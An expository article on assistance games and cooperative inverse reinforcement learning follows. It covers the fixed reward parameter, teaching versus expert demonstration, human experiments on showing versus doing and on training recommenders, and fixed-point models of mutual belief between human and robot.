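# Fixed reward parameters and the teaching human in assistance games

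## What is an assistance game, and what does it hold fixed?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a human and a robot working on a shared task. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The robot has to infer what the human wants from the human's actions while helping with the task. In this literature, "robot" includes software assistants as well as physical machines.

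Assistance games are motivated by the difficulty of writing down a good objective. A vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt earns the most by dumping the dirt back on the carpet and cleaning it up again. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat this textbook example and conclude that engineers should not put a specific purpose into the machine. Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is the standard form of the assistance game. It represents all the differences between what one possible human wants and what another wants with a single reward parameter, θ (theta), which is hidden from the robot. The value of θ is drawn at random before play starts, the human sees it, and it stays fixed until the end.

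### A kitchen with a robot in it

Suppose that Ines shares a kitchen with a robot and wants coffee this morning, though she might have wanted tea. The state is the condition of the kitchen at one moment, including where the tins are, whether the kettle is full, and what is on the table. Actions move the kitchen from one state to the next, though they sometimes go wrong. A reward function assigns a number to what happens, such as 1 when the right drink reaches the table and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. If the next state depends only on the present state and action, this setup is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of one agent acting over time. In the ordinary planning problem, the agent knows the reward function and looks for the policy that yields the most reward.

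The robot in Ines's kitchen does not know θ, so it holds a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible value of θ. Here it assigns one half to coffee and one half to tea. When Ines reaches for the coffee tin, the robot revises its belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each value by the probability that a person with that value would have done what Ines did, then rescales the products so that they sum to one. To do this it needs a human model, an assumption about how a person with given wants behaves.

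The usual human model is noisily rational. In the notation used here, the version that Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, adopt is

P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q_θ(s, a)).

Q_θ(s, a) is the long-run reward that a person with parameter θ can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Better actions are exponentially more probable, and the coefficient β sets how strongly she favours them. (Milli and Dragan divide by a "temperature" instead of multiplying by β, which is equivalent.) If reaching for the right tin is worth 1 more than reaching for the wrong one, and β is 2, Ines picks the right tin 88 percent of the time. Seeing her reach for the coffee once raises the robot's confidence that she wants coffee from 50 to 88 percent, and seeing it a second time raises it to 98. At β = 0 her behaviour carries no information, so the robot's confidence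 stays at 50 percent however long it watches. At a very large β, a single accidental reach for the tea would almost convince the robot that she wants tea.

### Inverse reinforcement learning and its two flaws

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pose it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), extracts a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) discusses IRL alongside behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrator's actions directly. One advantage of learning the reward instead of copying the actions is that a robot that knows Ines wants coffee can still serve her when someone has moved the coffee tin.

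But a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour, a problem Ng and Russell call degeneracy. A function that gives zero reward everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits anything Ines could do. Ng and Russell use heuristics to pick one candidate, preferring a reward function that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. A Bayesian robot instead keeps all the candidates and weights them.

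Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in trying to build a helpful robot with IRL alone, by having it watch a human, infer her reward function and act on it. One is that, taken literally, this method has the robot adopt the human's reward function as its own, so a robot that watches Ines get coffee every morning ends up seeking coffee for itself. This is easily fixed by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximising reward for Ines, so that only its estimate of what this involves changes.

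The other flaw, which is harder to repair, is that IRL assumes the person does the task efficiently, as though nobody were there to learn from it. Watching someone make coffee efficiently is a poor way to learn how to make it. Ines would teach the robot more by showing it where she keeps the spare supplies and explaining what to do about a pot left on the hot plate. The robot would learn more by asking about the button with the puffy steam symbol, or by trying to make coffee under supervision, even if the result were undrinkable. Standard IRL allows none of this, because the robot only watches while the human does the task. CIRL makes both of them players with the same payoff, which gives the human a reason to teach.

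### The game, piece by piece

A CIRL game has these components:

- S, the set of world states. Both players see the current state.
- A^H and A^R, the actions open to the human and to the robot. The two sets can differ: perhaps only Ines can taste the coffee.
- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions.
- Θ, the set of possible values of the reward parameter θ.
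- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the shared reward function, which maps a state, a pair of actions and a parameter to a number.
- P₀(s, θ), the prior, a probability distribution over the starting state and θ together. Both players know it.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1. Reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γ^t of its face value.

Play begins when chance draws a starting state and a parameter from P₀: an empty table, both tins on the shelf, and θ = coffee. Ines observes θ and the robot does not. Both look at the kitchen and choose their actions at the same time. Ines reaches for the coffee tin. The robot, still at fifty-fifty, fills the kettle, which is a sensible thing to do whichever drink she wants. Each sees what the other did, both receive R for that state, pair of actions and θ, and T yields the next state. The robot updates its belief to 88 percent coffee and, in the following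 round, goes for the coffee pot and leaves the teapot where it is. (Some later versions have the players take turns. Little hangs on this here.)

The robot "receives" the reward only in the sense that the reward measures how well it does. Its policy takes only past states and actions as inputs, so it cannot observe the reward and infer θ from it. All its evidence about θ comes from the state of the kitchen and Ines's actions.

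*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the belief update depends on the human's entire policy, not just the action she took, because the policy determines how probable that action was under each goal. If Ines always takes down the coffee tin first because it stands in front of the tea, her reach gives no evidence about θ, but if she touches the tin only when she wants coffee, the same reach shows that she wants coffee.

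The human and the robot do best with the pair of policies that has the highest expected discounted reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that finding this pair reduces to a decision problem for a single agent.

### An older model with the human in the scenery

Before CIRL, Fern and Tadepalli (2010) introduced the hidden-goal MDP, which formalises help for someone whose goal the helper cannot see. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) developed it at length in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. A person begins an episode by selecting a goal from a finite list, for instance one of the dishes she might cook. The assistant sees the kitchen and her actions but not the goal, and the two alternate turns until they reach a goal state or run out of time. All rewards are defined from the person's point of view. This model is very close to CIRL, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat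 it as the special case in which θ encodes a goal state.

Fern and colleagues treat the human as part of the environment, while CIRL makes her a second decision-maker. Their problem definition includes her policy alongside the transition function. The policy gives the probability of each of her actions in each state under each goal, and it need not be optimal in any sense. When the assistant does not know the policy in advance, it learns one, starting from the presumption that she is "close to rational". In either case, she responds to the current state and her own goal, and never chooses an action in order to inform the assistant. In CIRL, her behaviour can also depend on how she expects the robot to interpret it.

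Both models draw the hidden quantity once and then hold it fixed, but the hidden-goal MDP draws a new one each episode. The person's goal only has to stay the same for one dinner, and tomorrow she selects another. The longer the game lasts, the less realistic a static θ becomes, so it is a mild idealisation for a robot that helps for an afternoon but a severe one for a robot that helps for ten years.

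### Four commitments in one word

Calling θ fixed means four things: θ is constant over time, no action affects it, the human knows it from the start, and it does not depend on how either player interprets the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state only the constancy and the human's knowledge explicitly, describing the parameters as static and observed only by the human. The other two properties follow from the form of the definition. T gives a next world state but no next θ, so actions cannot change θ. θ is drawn at random before either player has interpreted the other's behaviour, and R does not take either player's beliefs about the other as an input.

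These commitments can fail independently. Only constancy fails in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author, Stuart Russell, with the original CIRL work. The human and assistant play T rounds, and the preference may differ in every round, but the change is exogenous because nature fixes the whole sequence before play begins. Ines may want coffee at eight and tea at four, as long as nothing that happens in the kitchen affects what she wants. The human sees each preference as its round arrives, so the assumption that she knows it from the start weakens to her knowing it when she needs it.

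Under these conditions, an assistant can still learn to help when the human's preferences change, provided that they change on their own. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success against the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight, where the human's policy maps preferences to actions and the assistant's maps her actions to responses. They give polynomial-time algorithms whose average reward falls short of 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of that benchmark by an amount that shrinks to zero as T grows. Their assistant sees the reward after each round, which makes its task easier than that of the CIRL robot.

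The guarantee depends on the assumption that play does not affect preferences. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that it fails when nature can pick each preference after studying the history of play. In a game with ten possible preferences and nine signals, suppose the pair scores only when the assistant names the current preference. In hindsight, some pair of policies would have been right in at least nine rounds out of ten, but nature can limit the actual players to half, which is less than 63 percent of that benchmark. This is a worst case, in which preferences are chosen to defeat the players, and people's taste in hot drinks does not work that way.

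Other models drop that assumption by definition. *NOPA* (2023), a method for home assistants, gives the person's goal its own transition function, p(g′ | s, g, a, s′), where a is the helper's action, so the person's next goal can depend on the help they have just received. The robot influences a preference when it makes that preference different from what it would have been had the robot done nothing. A preference can therefore be influenced without visibly changing. If Ines was about to lose her taste for coffee and the robot's excellent coffee prevented that, the robot influenced her preference even though it stayed the same all year.

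An assistance game can drop the assumption that the human knows θ and keep all the others. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) proposes a model of this kind. The payoffs of several options are drawn at random once and then stay fixed, but the human has to discover them by trying the options, like someone rearranging a desk to find out what suits her. In each round, she suggests an option and the robot decides which one to carry out. She then experiences the reward, while the robot sees only her suggestions and its own choices.

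Suppose first that Ines knows what she likes and only occasionally suggests the wrong option. A robot that always carries out her most frequent suggestion has a finite total expected loss, however long they play. Now suppose she is still learning what she likes and greedily suggests whatever has paid best so far. Chan and colleagues prove that, in some problems, she and the same robot can get stuck on an inferior option forever. For example, if her first cup of tea is stale, she could keep suggesting coffee and never find out that she prefers tea. Her early choices may look like changing preferences when only her knowledge of them is changing. The robot's actions affect what she learns about θ, her reward parameters, but don't change θ.

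Independence from interpretation is the least familiar of the four commitments, and some apparent counterexamples don't violate it. To model a person who is teaching, Milli and Dragan add a term to the reward that guides her behaviour. The term is a coefficient κ times the increase in the robot's belief in the true reward function. Her behaviour now depends on how the robot interprets her, but the true reward function she is trying to convey stays the same.

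The assumption that θ is fixed does fail if Ines likes a coffee made for her as a kindness but dislikes one that arrives because the robot mistook her yawn for an order. She may know this about herself, and her preference may stay the same all morning, whatever the robot does. Whether she wants the coffee still depends on whether the robot was built to treat yawns as orders. A defender of CIRL can reply that the robot's way of reading her is another fact about the world, so it belongs in the state and θ can stay fixed. That may work, but the state then contains the players' interpretations of each other, and the reward function no longer describes something that was settled before they met.

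Each of these departures alone leaves much of the original model intact. But people who live with a robot will probably depart from the model in several ways at once. They will teach the robot, guess what it has understood, and change their minds, sometimes because of the robot. The question is whether the assumption of a fixed reward parameter still holds when these departures are combined, and in which of the four senses.

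## Why would the human teach the robot instead of simply acting well?

The human has a reason to teach because she and the robot share a reward, but whether a particular lesson is worth giving depends on how much reward she gives up to teach it and how much it improves the robot's later work. The 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contains a game small enough to calculate both by hand.

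### Paperclips and staples

A human and a robot make office supplies. The human's reward parameter θ is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much she cares about paperclips relative to staples. A pile of p paperclips and q staples is worth

θp + (1 − θ)q.

At θ = 1 only paperclips count, at θ = 0 only staples do, and at θ = 0.5 every item is worth half a point. The robot initially treats all values of θ as equally likely.

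The human moves first and makes two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each by itself. This is a minimal case of apprenticeship learning, in which a human demonstrates during a learning phase and the robot then works alone during a deployment phase.

The value of a batch is linear in θ, so the robot can average over its belief by replacing θ with its mean, m. It then expects 90m from paperclips, 90(1 − m) from staples and 50 from the mixed batch. It should make paperclips if m is above 5/9, staples if m is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between. Theorem 2 of the paper gives the general result that the robot's best policy in the deployment phase maximises reward for its mean estimate of θ. A robot that is certain θ is 0.5 and a robot that thinks θ is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, should therefore both make the mixed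 batch. The theorem applies because the robot will get no more evidence about θ. If the two robots could still ask a question, only the second would have a good reason to ask one.

Suppose the human simply acts well, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call demonstration by expert. She takes the action with the highest reward on her own turn and ignores what the robot will learn from it. Two paperclips earn her 2θ, two staples earn 2(1 − θ), and one of each earns 1. So she makes two paperclips when θ is above 0.5 and two staples when it is below. She makes one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5, where all three options tie.

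| Human makes | Robot concludes | Robot makes | Total reward | Total at θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | θ is below 0.5, with mean 0.25 | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | θ is 0.5 | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | θ is above 0.5, with mean 0.75 | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

(The totals add the human's two items to the robot's batch, without discounting.)

A human with θ = 0.49 likes staples very slightly more than paperclips. If she acts as an expert, she makes two staples. The robot cannot distinguish her from someone who places no value on paperclips, so it makes 90 staples and the pair earns 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot's batch is worth 50 instead of 45.9, so the pair earns 51.

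The same comparison gives the range of θ over which she should do this. One of each beats two paperclips when 92θ < 51, so θ must be below 51/92, or about 0.554. Swapping paperclips and staples turns θ into 1 − θ, so one of each beats two staples when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. The teacher therefore makes one of each over about 11 percent of the possible values of θ, while the expert does so at only a single value. The teacher's range is slightly narrower than the range from 4/9 to 5/9 in which a fully informed robot would make the mixed batch, because at the edges of the robot's range the mixed batch is barely better than the alternative and the human's sacrifice outweighs the gain.

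Once the human teaches, the robot should update what it takes her actions to mean. One of each now indicates a θ somewhere in the band, with a mean that is still 0.5. Two staples indicate a mean of about 0.22, and two paperclips a mean of about 0.78. The robot's best batches are the same as before, so neither player can gain by changing policy. Each policy is a best response to the other, meaning that it earns the most available against it, and such a pair is an equilibrium. (It is not the only one, since the two could also settle on a reversed code in which two staples ask for paperclips.)

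Averaged over all values of θ, expert play earns 69 points, teaching earns 69.27, and the total would be 69.28 if the robot knew θ from the start. Teaching recovers about 98 percent of the points lost to the robot's ignorance, but in this game that loss is very small. Most humans have a θ well away from the middle, and for them acting well is already informative enough. The example proves that teaching can raise the score, but it gives no reason to expect that the gain is usually large.

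### An assumption that gives people a reason to break it

Theorem 3 generalises from the example to an existence claim: there are apprenticeship games in which expert demonstration is not the human's best response to a robot that expects expert demonstration. If π^E is the expert policy and br(π) is the best response to a policy π, then

br(br(π^E)) ≠ π^E.

The inner br is the robot's best response to an expert. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this response is to use inverse reinforcement learning and then act on the mean estimate. The outer br is the human's best response to a robot that learns this way. If expert demonstration were stable, the human's best response would be the expert policy again, but in the paperclips game it is the teaching policy.

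This matters because many methods for learning from demonstrations assume that the demonstrator is an expert in this sense. The assumption is reasonable for recordings of people who didn't know a machine would learn from them, but much less so for someone who is demonstrating a task to her own robot and will have to live with the result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to optimise their demonstrations for fast learning. They add that inaccurate assumptions about users are notorious for exposing bugs in software.

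In the paperclips game, the mistake is harmless. If the human makes one of each, a robot that still expects an expert will conclude that θ is exactly 0.5, when θ could be anywhere in the band. The robot is overconfident, but its mean is right, and by Theorem 2 only the mean affects its batch. The overconfidence would do harm if the robot could check with the human first, because a robot that is sure of θ has no reason to check.

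### Instructive demonstrations on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea in a larger simulated problem in 2016. A simulated human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the available time, starting from the centre. The robot then starts again from a random square and chooses its own moves. Both players know the positions of several points on the grid, each surrounded by a smooth bump of value. The reward parameter θ is a list of weights between −1 and 1, one for each bump, so some places are worth visiting and others are worth avoiding.

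An expert demonstrator heads straight for the square with the highest reward and stays there. The robot learns little beyond where that square is, which is a problem if it later starts on the far side of the map. The paper's illustration has two good areas, and the instructive demonstrator visits both.

Computing the human's exact best response is expensive, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. When rewards are linear in the features of a state (here, its closeness to each bump), a robot that expects an expert will try to match the feature totals that it saw in the demonstration. The human can use this. She works out the feature totals φ_θ that the robot would expect to see from someone with her true θ, and then picks the path τ that maximises

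φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

The first term is the reward she collects along the path, where φ(τ) is the path's own feature totals. The second is a penalty for showing the robot misleading totals, and η sets how much reward she will give up to avoid that.

They compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly sampled reward parameters, in versions of the problem with 3 and with 10 features. Their main measure was regret, the reward the robot loses by acting on its estimate of θ instead of the true value. They also measured how far the estimated rewards were from the true ones, and how much the behaviour implied by the two differed. Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures with either number of features. On the two secondary measures, the advantage was larger with 3 features, which they took as a sign that a shorter list of weights is easier to teach.

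A follow-up experiment varied λ, the parameter in the robot's learning method that sets how competent it expects the human to be. It plays the same role as β in the noisily rational model. Regret was lowest at intermediate values of λ. At λ = 0 the robot learns nothing, just as at β = 0. At very high λ it expects the single best path, and since many values of θ share the same best path, the human can't show the robot which of them is hers. At intermediate values, a slightly different route is slightly better evidence for one θ than for another, so she can use her choice of route to indicate her θ. A robot that allows for moderate noise is therefore easier to teach, even though this human's detours are deliberate.

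Unlike real users, she also knows exactly which algorithm the robot is running and solves an optimisation problem to suit it.

### Do people show as well as do?

In the same year, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, tested whether people demonstrate a task differently when they are trying to teach it. Their model of a teacher starts from an observer who watches a path and infers the reward function R by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the demonstrator is simply doing the task. The teacher then favours paths that lead this observer to the right answer:

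P_showing(path | R) ∝ P_observing(R | path)^α.

The exponent α sets how strongly she favours them. Ho and colleagues use number concepts to illustrate that a good example fits the concept and also rules out the alternatives. Both {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are sets of even numbers, but a learner who saw only the first would probably conclude that "even" means "the number 2".

Their first experiment used a grid with three possible goals and 60 participants recruited online, one of whom they excluded. They paid half of the participants for reaching the goal, and told the other half that their bonus depended on how well a partner did after watching them. Reaching the goal already reveals which one it is, so the route didn't strictly need to be informative. Participants who were showing the task to a partner still took an informative route on an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with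 1.05 for those who were only doing the task. On trials with the remaining goal, the model predicted no difference, but the participants who were showing swerved more. Ho and colleagues suggest that they may have been trying to signal a direct approach.

The second experiment is closer to an assistance game. Participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal worth points. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which gives eight possible reward functions, and every participant played all eight. Ho and colleagues excluded two of the 60 participants for missing data. Everyone earned money for their own score and knew which colours were safe. Those in the Show group were also told that an observer would watch their path and apply what it taught them to a different grid, and that the observer's points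 would add to the participant's own bonus.

The Do group took efficient routes. The Show group wandered across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and crossed back and forth between safe colours. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the Do group. After first stepping on a coloured tile, they spent 87 percent of their moves on coloured tiles, compared with 82 percent in the Do group. These differences match the teaching model. That model also fitted the Show group's behaviour better than a standard planning model did, while the planning model fitted the Do group's behaviour better.

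Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of human paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which has no notion that anyone might be teaching it. It recovered the true rewards better from the showing paths. This is the real-data counterpart of the grid simulation: teaching helped even a learner that misunderstood what the teacher was doing. (Milli and Dragan later reused these demonstrations to test whether a robot should assume that it is being taught.)

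This experiment differs from the setting of Theorem 3 in two ways. First, participants believed they were teaching a person. In later work, Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that communicative demonstration depends on a shared understanding that the actor means to convey something, which gives a pause or a repetition its special significance. People might not bother with loops if they didn't expect a machine to interpret them as teaching. Second, participants did not have to give up reward to teach. Safe tiles and extra steps carried no penalty, and the two groups earned about the same number of points. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people will sacrifice some reward to teach, as the human in the paperclips game does.

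### Training a recommender

Most people have probably had more practice teaching recommender systems than any other machine. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) defines a naive user as one who gives the best response to each song or video at that moment. A strategic user chooses her responses to maximise her total enjoyment over many recommendations, based on how she thinks the algorithm works. The naive user corresponds to the expert demonstrator, and the strategic user to the human who plays a best response. Under this definition, her true preferences are the same in either case, so θ can stay fixed while her behaviour changes with the algorithm.

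To test for strategic behaviour, Cen and colleagues built a music player and used it in a laboratory experiment with 750 participants, 657 of whom were included in the analysis. Everyone heard randomly chosen songs, whatever they clicked, so differences in behaviour could only come from what they believed. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, and the other half thought the study was about the general population's musical taste. Before the main session, the researchers also told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest neither.

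People who thought the algorithm tracked likes and dislikes used the like and dislike buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who thought it tracked listening time. The listening-time group used the buttons less than the group with no information, even though the listening-time instructions never mentioned them. This makes it harder to argue that participants were just doing what the experimenters hinted at.

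Participants who expected recommendations also rated 3.6 more songs, skipped more songs within the first five seconds and spent less time on each one. Cen and colleagues suggest that they were giving up some listening pleasure to provide more feedback, which is the trade that the human makes at θ = 0.49. Expecting recommendations led frequent users of music services to rate 4.7 more songs, compared with 1.5 more for infrequent users. Frequent users have more to gain from practised teaching because they use the services more often.

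One result fits the theory less well. People who stood to gain recommendations should have paid the closest attention to what the algorithm was tracking, but Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence that they did. Information about the tracking changed behaviour to a similar degree among people who had been promised no recommendations. Habits from real music apps or a general willingness to be helpful could produce this pattern, and neither requires anyone to work out a best response.

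The experiment ended with a question about whether participants ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. About 47 percent described clear cases of doing so on real platforms. That figure is rough because Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. One person gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they love punk and wanted to hear similar bands. Others avoid "liking" songs they enjoy, for fear of getting too many of the same kind. Both are teaching a learner that they expect to overgeneralise, and a system that treated their clicks as sincere ratings would infer the opposite of what they think of the song.

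Not all of the answers describe teaching. Some people browse privately to keep embarrassing interests out of their profile, and one tries to be "purposefully unpredictable". A platform has its own commercial aims, so it doesn't fully share a reward with its users, and they may have good reasons to hide things from it. Another participant didn't want to be pigeonholed because "what I like today might not be what I will like tomorrow". Interpreting this person's clicks more accurately would not be enough, because the complaint is about treating θ as constant.

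Cen and colleagues could not say how well their results carry over to real platforms, where nobody tells users how the algorithm works, and they called for field experiments. Later papers describe signs of the same behaviour on such platforms. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) starts from the observation that users of platforms such as TikTok, X and YouTube interact with content strategically to influence future recommendations, and that on some platforms they have formed large grassroots movements to get others to join in. These movements teach the algorithm as a group, and they may be trying to change what everybody's feed contains. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how users give feedback, reviews research in which people deliberately shape their feeds, guided by "folk theories" of how the algorithms work. This is good evidence that the behaviour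 exists outside the laboratory, but weaker evidence about how common it is or how much of it works, because users with a wrong folk theory may teach the algorithm something they didn't intend.

### Paying for the lesson

The clearest evidence that people will give up money to teach a machine comes from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Someone who only wants money should accept any positive offer. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the game to test whether people respond differently when their decisions train an AI, and whether they continue when the training does not benefit them. (Ho here is Chien-Ju Ho, not the Mark Ho of the tile experiments.) *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), by the same team, reported five studies and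 concluded that people change their behaviour to instil desired routines into AI.

According to WashU's account of the work, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants and payouts of between $1 and $6. Players who believed they were training an AI were consistently more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them a few dollars. Unlike the loops on the coloured tiles, this teaching could cost the teacher money, and it was aimed at a machine.

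In the theory, the human calculates that giving up some reward now to teach the robot will bring more reward later, but people could make the same choice without calculating anything. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three more experiments on whether the change in behaviour is deliberate or intuitive. According to a summary of the paper in the catalogue of Prolific, a company that recruits study participants, intuition is the better explanation. If that is right, people may teach without much of a model of the learner, and their lessons may not improve when the learner does.

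Privacy rules increasingly require companies to tell people that their behaviour will train an AI and to ask for consent. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, point out that the disclosure may itself change how people behave, and that those who agree may differ from those who refuse. A company that follows the rules may therefore collect demonstrations from people who know they are teaching, but process the data with algorithms that assume these people are not teaching.

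WashU also reports that players in the 2024 studies kept holding out for fair offers after hearing that their decisions no longer trained anything. A human playing a best response would have gone back to accepting unfair offers as soon as nobody was learning from her. Habit could explain why the players didn't, in which case θ did not change. But teaching fairness may also have made some players care more about it, in which case the teaching changed the parameter it was supposed to convey.

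## How can two agents model each other without an endless regress?

A human who teaches has to predict what the robot will learn from her, and a robot that knows she is teaching has to take her prediction into account. When Ines reaches for the coffee tin, the robot should consider what she thinks it already believes. If she thinks it knows she wants coffee, she is simply making coffee, but if she thinks it has no idea, the reach may be a deliberate hint. Before she reaches, Ines should in turn predict how the robot will interpret the reach, which depends on what the robot thinks she believes about its beliefs.

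*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) describes the general form of the regress. The robot needs a belief about θ, the human needs a belief about that belief to predict the robot, the robot needs a belief about hers to interpret her, and so on without end. Any game in which the players know different things can produce this hierarchy, even one with a single round. No computer can hold all of it, so a method for solving assistance games has to stop somewhere, and each stopping point brings its own assumption about how people behave.

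### An imagined coordinator

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid the regress by imagining a third party who plans for both players. This coordinator sees everything that both of them can see, including the state of the kitchen and all the actions so far, but it does not see θ. In each round it gives the robot an action and gives Ines a decision rule that lists an action for every value of θ, such as "reach for the coffee tin if you want coffee and for the tea tin if you want tea". Ines takes the action that the rule lists for her θ. The coordinator sees her action and updates its belief about θ.

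The coordinator is a single agent that cannot see the full state and acts on a belief about it, so its task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The 2016 paper proves in Theorem 1 that every CIRL game has such a POMDP with |S|·|Θ| hidden states, in which the coordinator can match the reward of any pair of policies. If the kitchen has 1,000 possible states and Ines might want either of two drinks, the POMDP has 2,000 hidden states, however long the game lasts.

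The regress disappears because anyone in the kitchen can work out the coordinator's belief, which depends only on the starting probabilities, the decision rules and the actions that everyone has seen. The robot's belief about θ is the same as the coordinator's, so Ines can calculate it too. The robot knows that she can, and the higher levels of the hierarchy add nothing new. As a corollary, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's actions depend only on the current state and its belief, and Ines's depend on those and θ.

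All of this requires θ to be the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't. Suppose Ines is still finding out what she likes, as in the bandit model of Chan and colleagues. Every sip gives her private evidence, so the robot can no longer tell what she thinks θ is. A coordinator could still plan for the pair, but its hidden state would have to include everything Ines had privately observed, which grows as the game goes on. Problems in which two agents share a reward but observe different things are called decentralised POMDPs, and general algorithms for them take doubly exponential time. A CIRL game is easier because Ines's only private information is θ, which she learns before play begins.

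The coordinator's rules also work only if Ines follows the rule she was given and the robot knows which rule that was. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the optimal pair of policies as the best the players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human observes θ. They concede that programming both players is "clearly infeasible in reality", though they suggest that the solution might help train people as teachers. A manufacturer can program the robot with its half of the plan, but Ines has never seen her half. If several plans are equally good, she can't deduce which one the manufacturer chose.

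### A fixed point

Fisac and colleagues replace the agreement with an assumption about human psychology. They assume that Ines is noisily rational and takes account of what the robot will learn from her, and the robot interprets her behaviour on that assumption. Her behaviour and the robot's interpretation of it then have to be consistent with each other.

A small calculation shows how the regress can settle. The robot starts by assigning equal probability to Ines wanting coffee and wanting tea. Ines reaches for a tin, and the robot then divides its effort between the two drinks. Reaching for the right tin is worth 0.5 more to her than reaching for the wrong one, whatever the robot learns, because it saves her a step. If the robot puts a share x of its effort into the right drink, the pair earns a further 1 − (1 − x)², so the robot does best by giving each drink a share equal to its probability.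 Ines has β = 2.

If Ines ignores what the robot learns, she picks the right tin 73 percent of the time. A robot that expects this will put 73 percent of its effort into whichever drink she reached for. Once Ines anticipates that, the right tin is worth another 0.46 to her, and she picks it 87 percent of the time. A robot that anticipates this change trusts her reach more, which gives her still more reason to get it right. The next three levels of mutual anticipation yield 92, 94 and 94 percent, and after that the figure barely moves. (A modeller could also just stop after a level or two.) Nobody has to climb through the levels one at a time, because their limit solves a single equation:

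p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 · (0.5 + 2p − 1))).

The p on the right-hand side is how reliable the robot expects Ines to be, and the p on the left is how reliable she is when she knows what the robot expects. The two are equal at about 94 percent, which is a fixed point, a value that the calculation returns unchanged.

Fisac and colleagues build this kind of consistency into every turn of a longer game. The human sees the robot's action before she chooses her own, since people can usually tell what a robot is about to do once it starts moving. Let b be the robot's belief about θ, and let Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; θ) be the total reward the pair can expect after these two actions. Four equations define the solution.

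The human follows the usual noisily rational model, with b added inside Q:

P(a^H | s, b, a^R; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; θ)).

Unlike in the standard version, an action here earns credit for improving the robot's belief, because a better-informed robot helps more in later turns.

The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using that policy as its human model:

b′(θ) ∝ P(a^H | s, b, a^R; θ) · b(θ).

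The robot itself is perfectly rational, but it has to average over what it doesn't know:

π^R(s, b) = argmax over a^R of Σ_{θ, a^H} b(θ) · P(a^H | s, b, a^R; θ) · Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; θ).

Finally, the value of a pair of actions is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; θ) = R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) + γ · E[Q(s′, b′, a′^H, π^R(s′, b′); θ)].

The expectation is over the next state and the human's next action. The equations are circular, because the value depends on the new belief b′, the new belief depends on the human's policy, and her policy depends on the value. In an ordinary POMDP, the planner knows the rule for updating beliefs in advance, but here it has to find that rule along with the values. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the last turn, where nothing remains to influence, so Q is just the immediate reward. At each earlier turn, they look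 for values and interpretations that are consistent with each other, as in the calculation with the tins.

The human gets no reward for teaching itself in any of the equations. The framework adapts Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths's (2014) account of human teaching, in which the teacher wants the learner to believe the truth. In this game, the human wants dinner and teaches the robot only to the extent that doing so makes it more useful.

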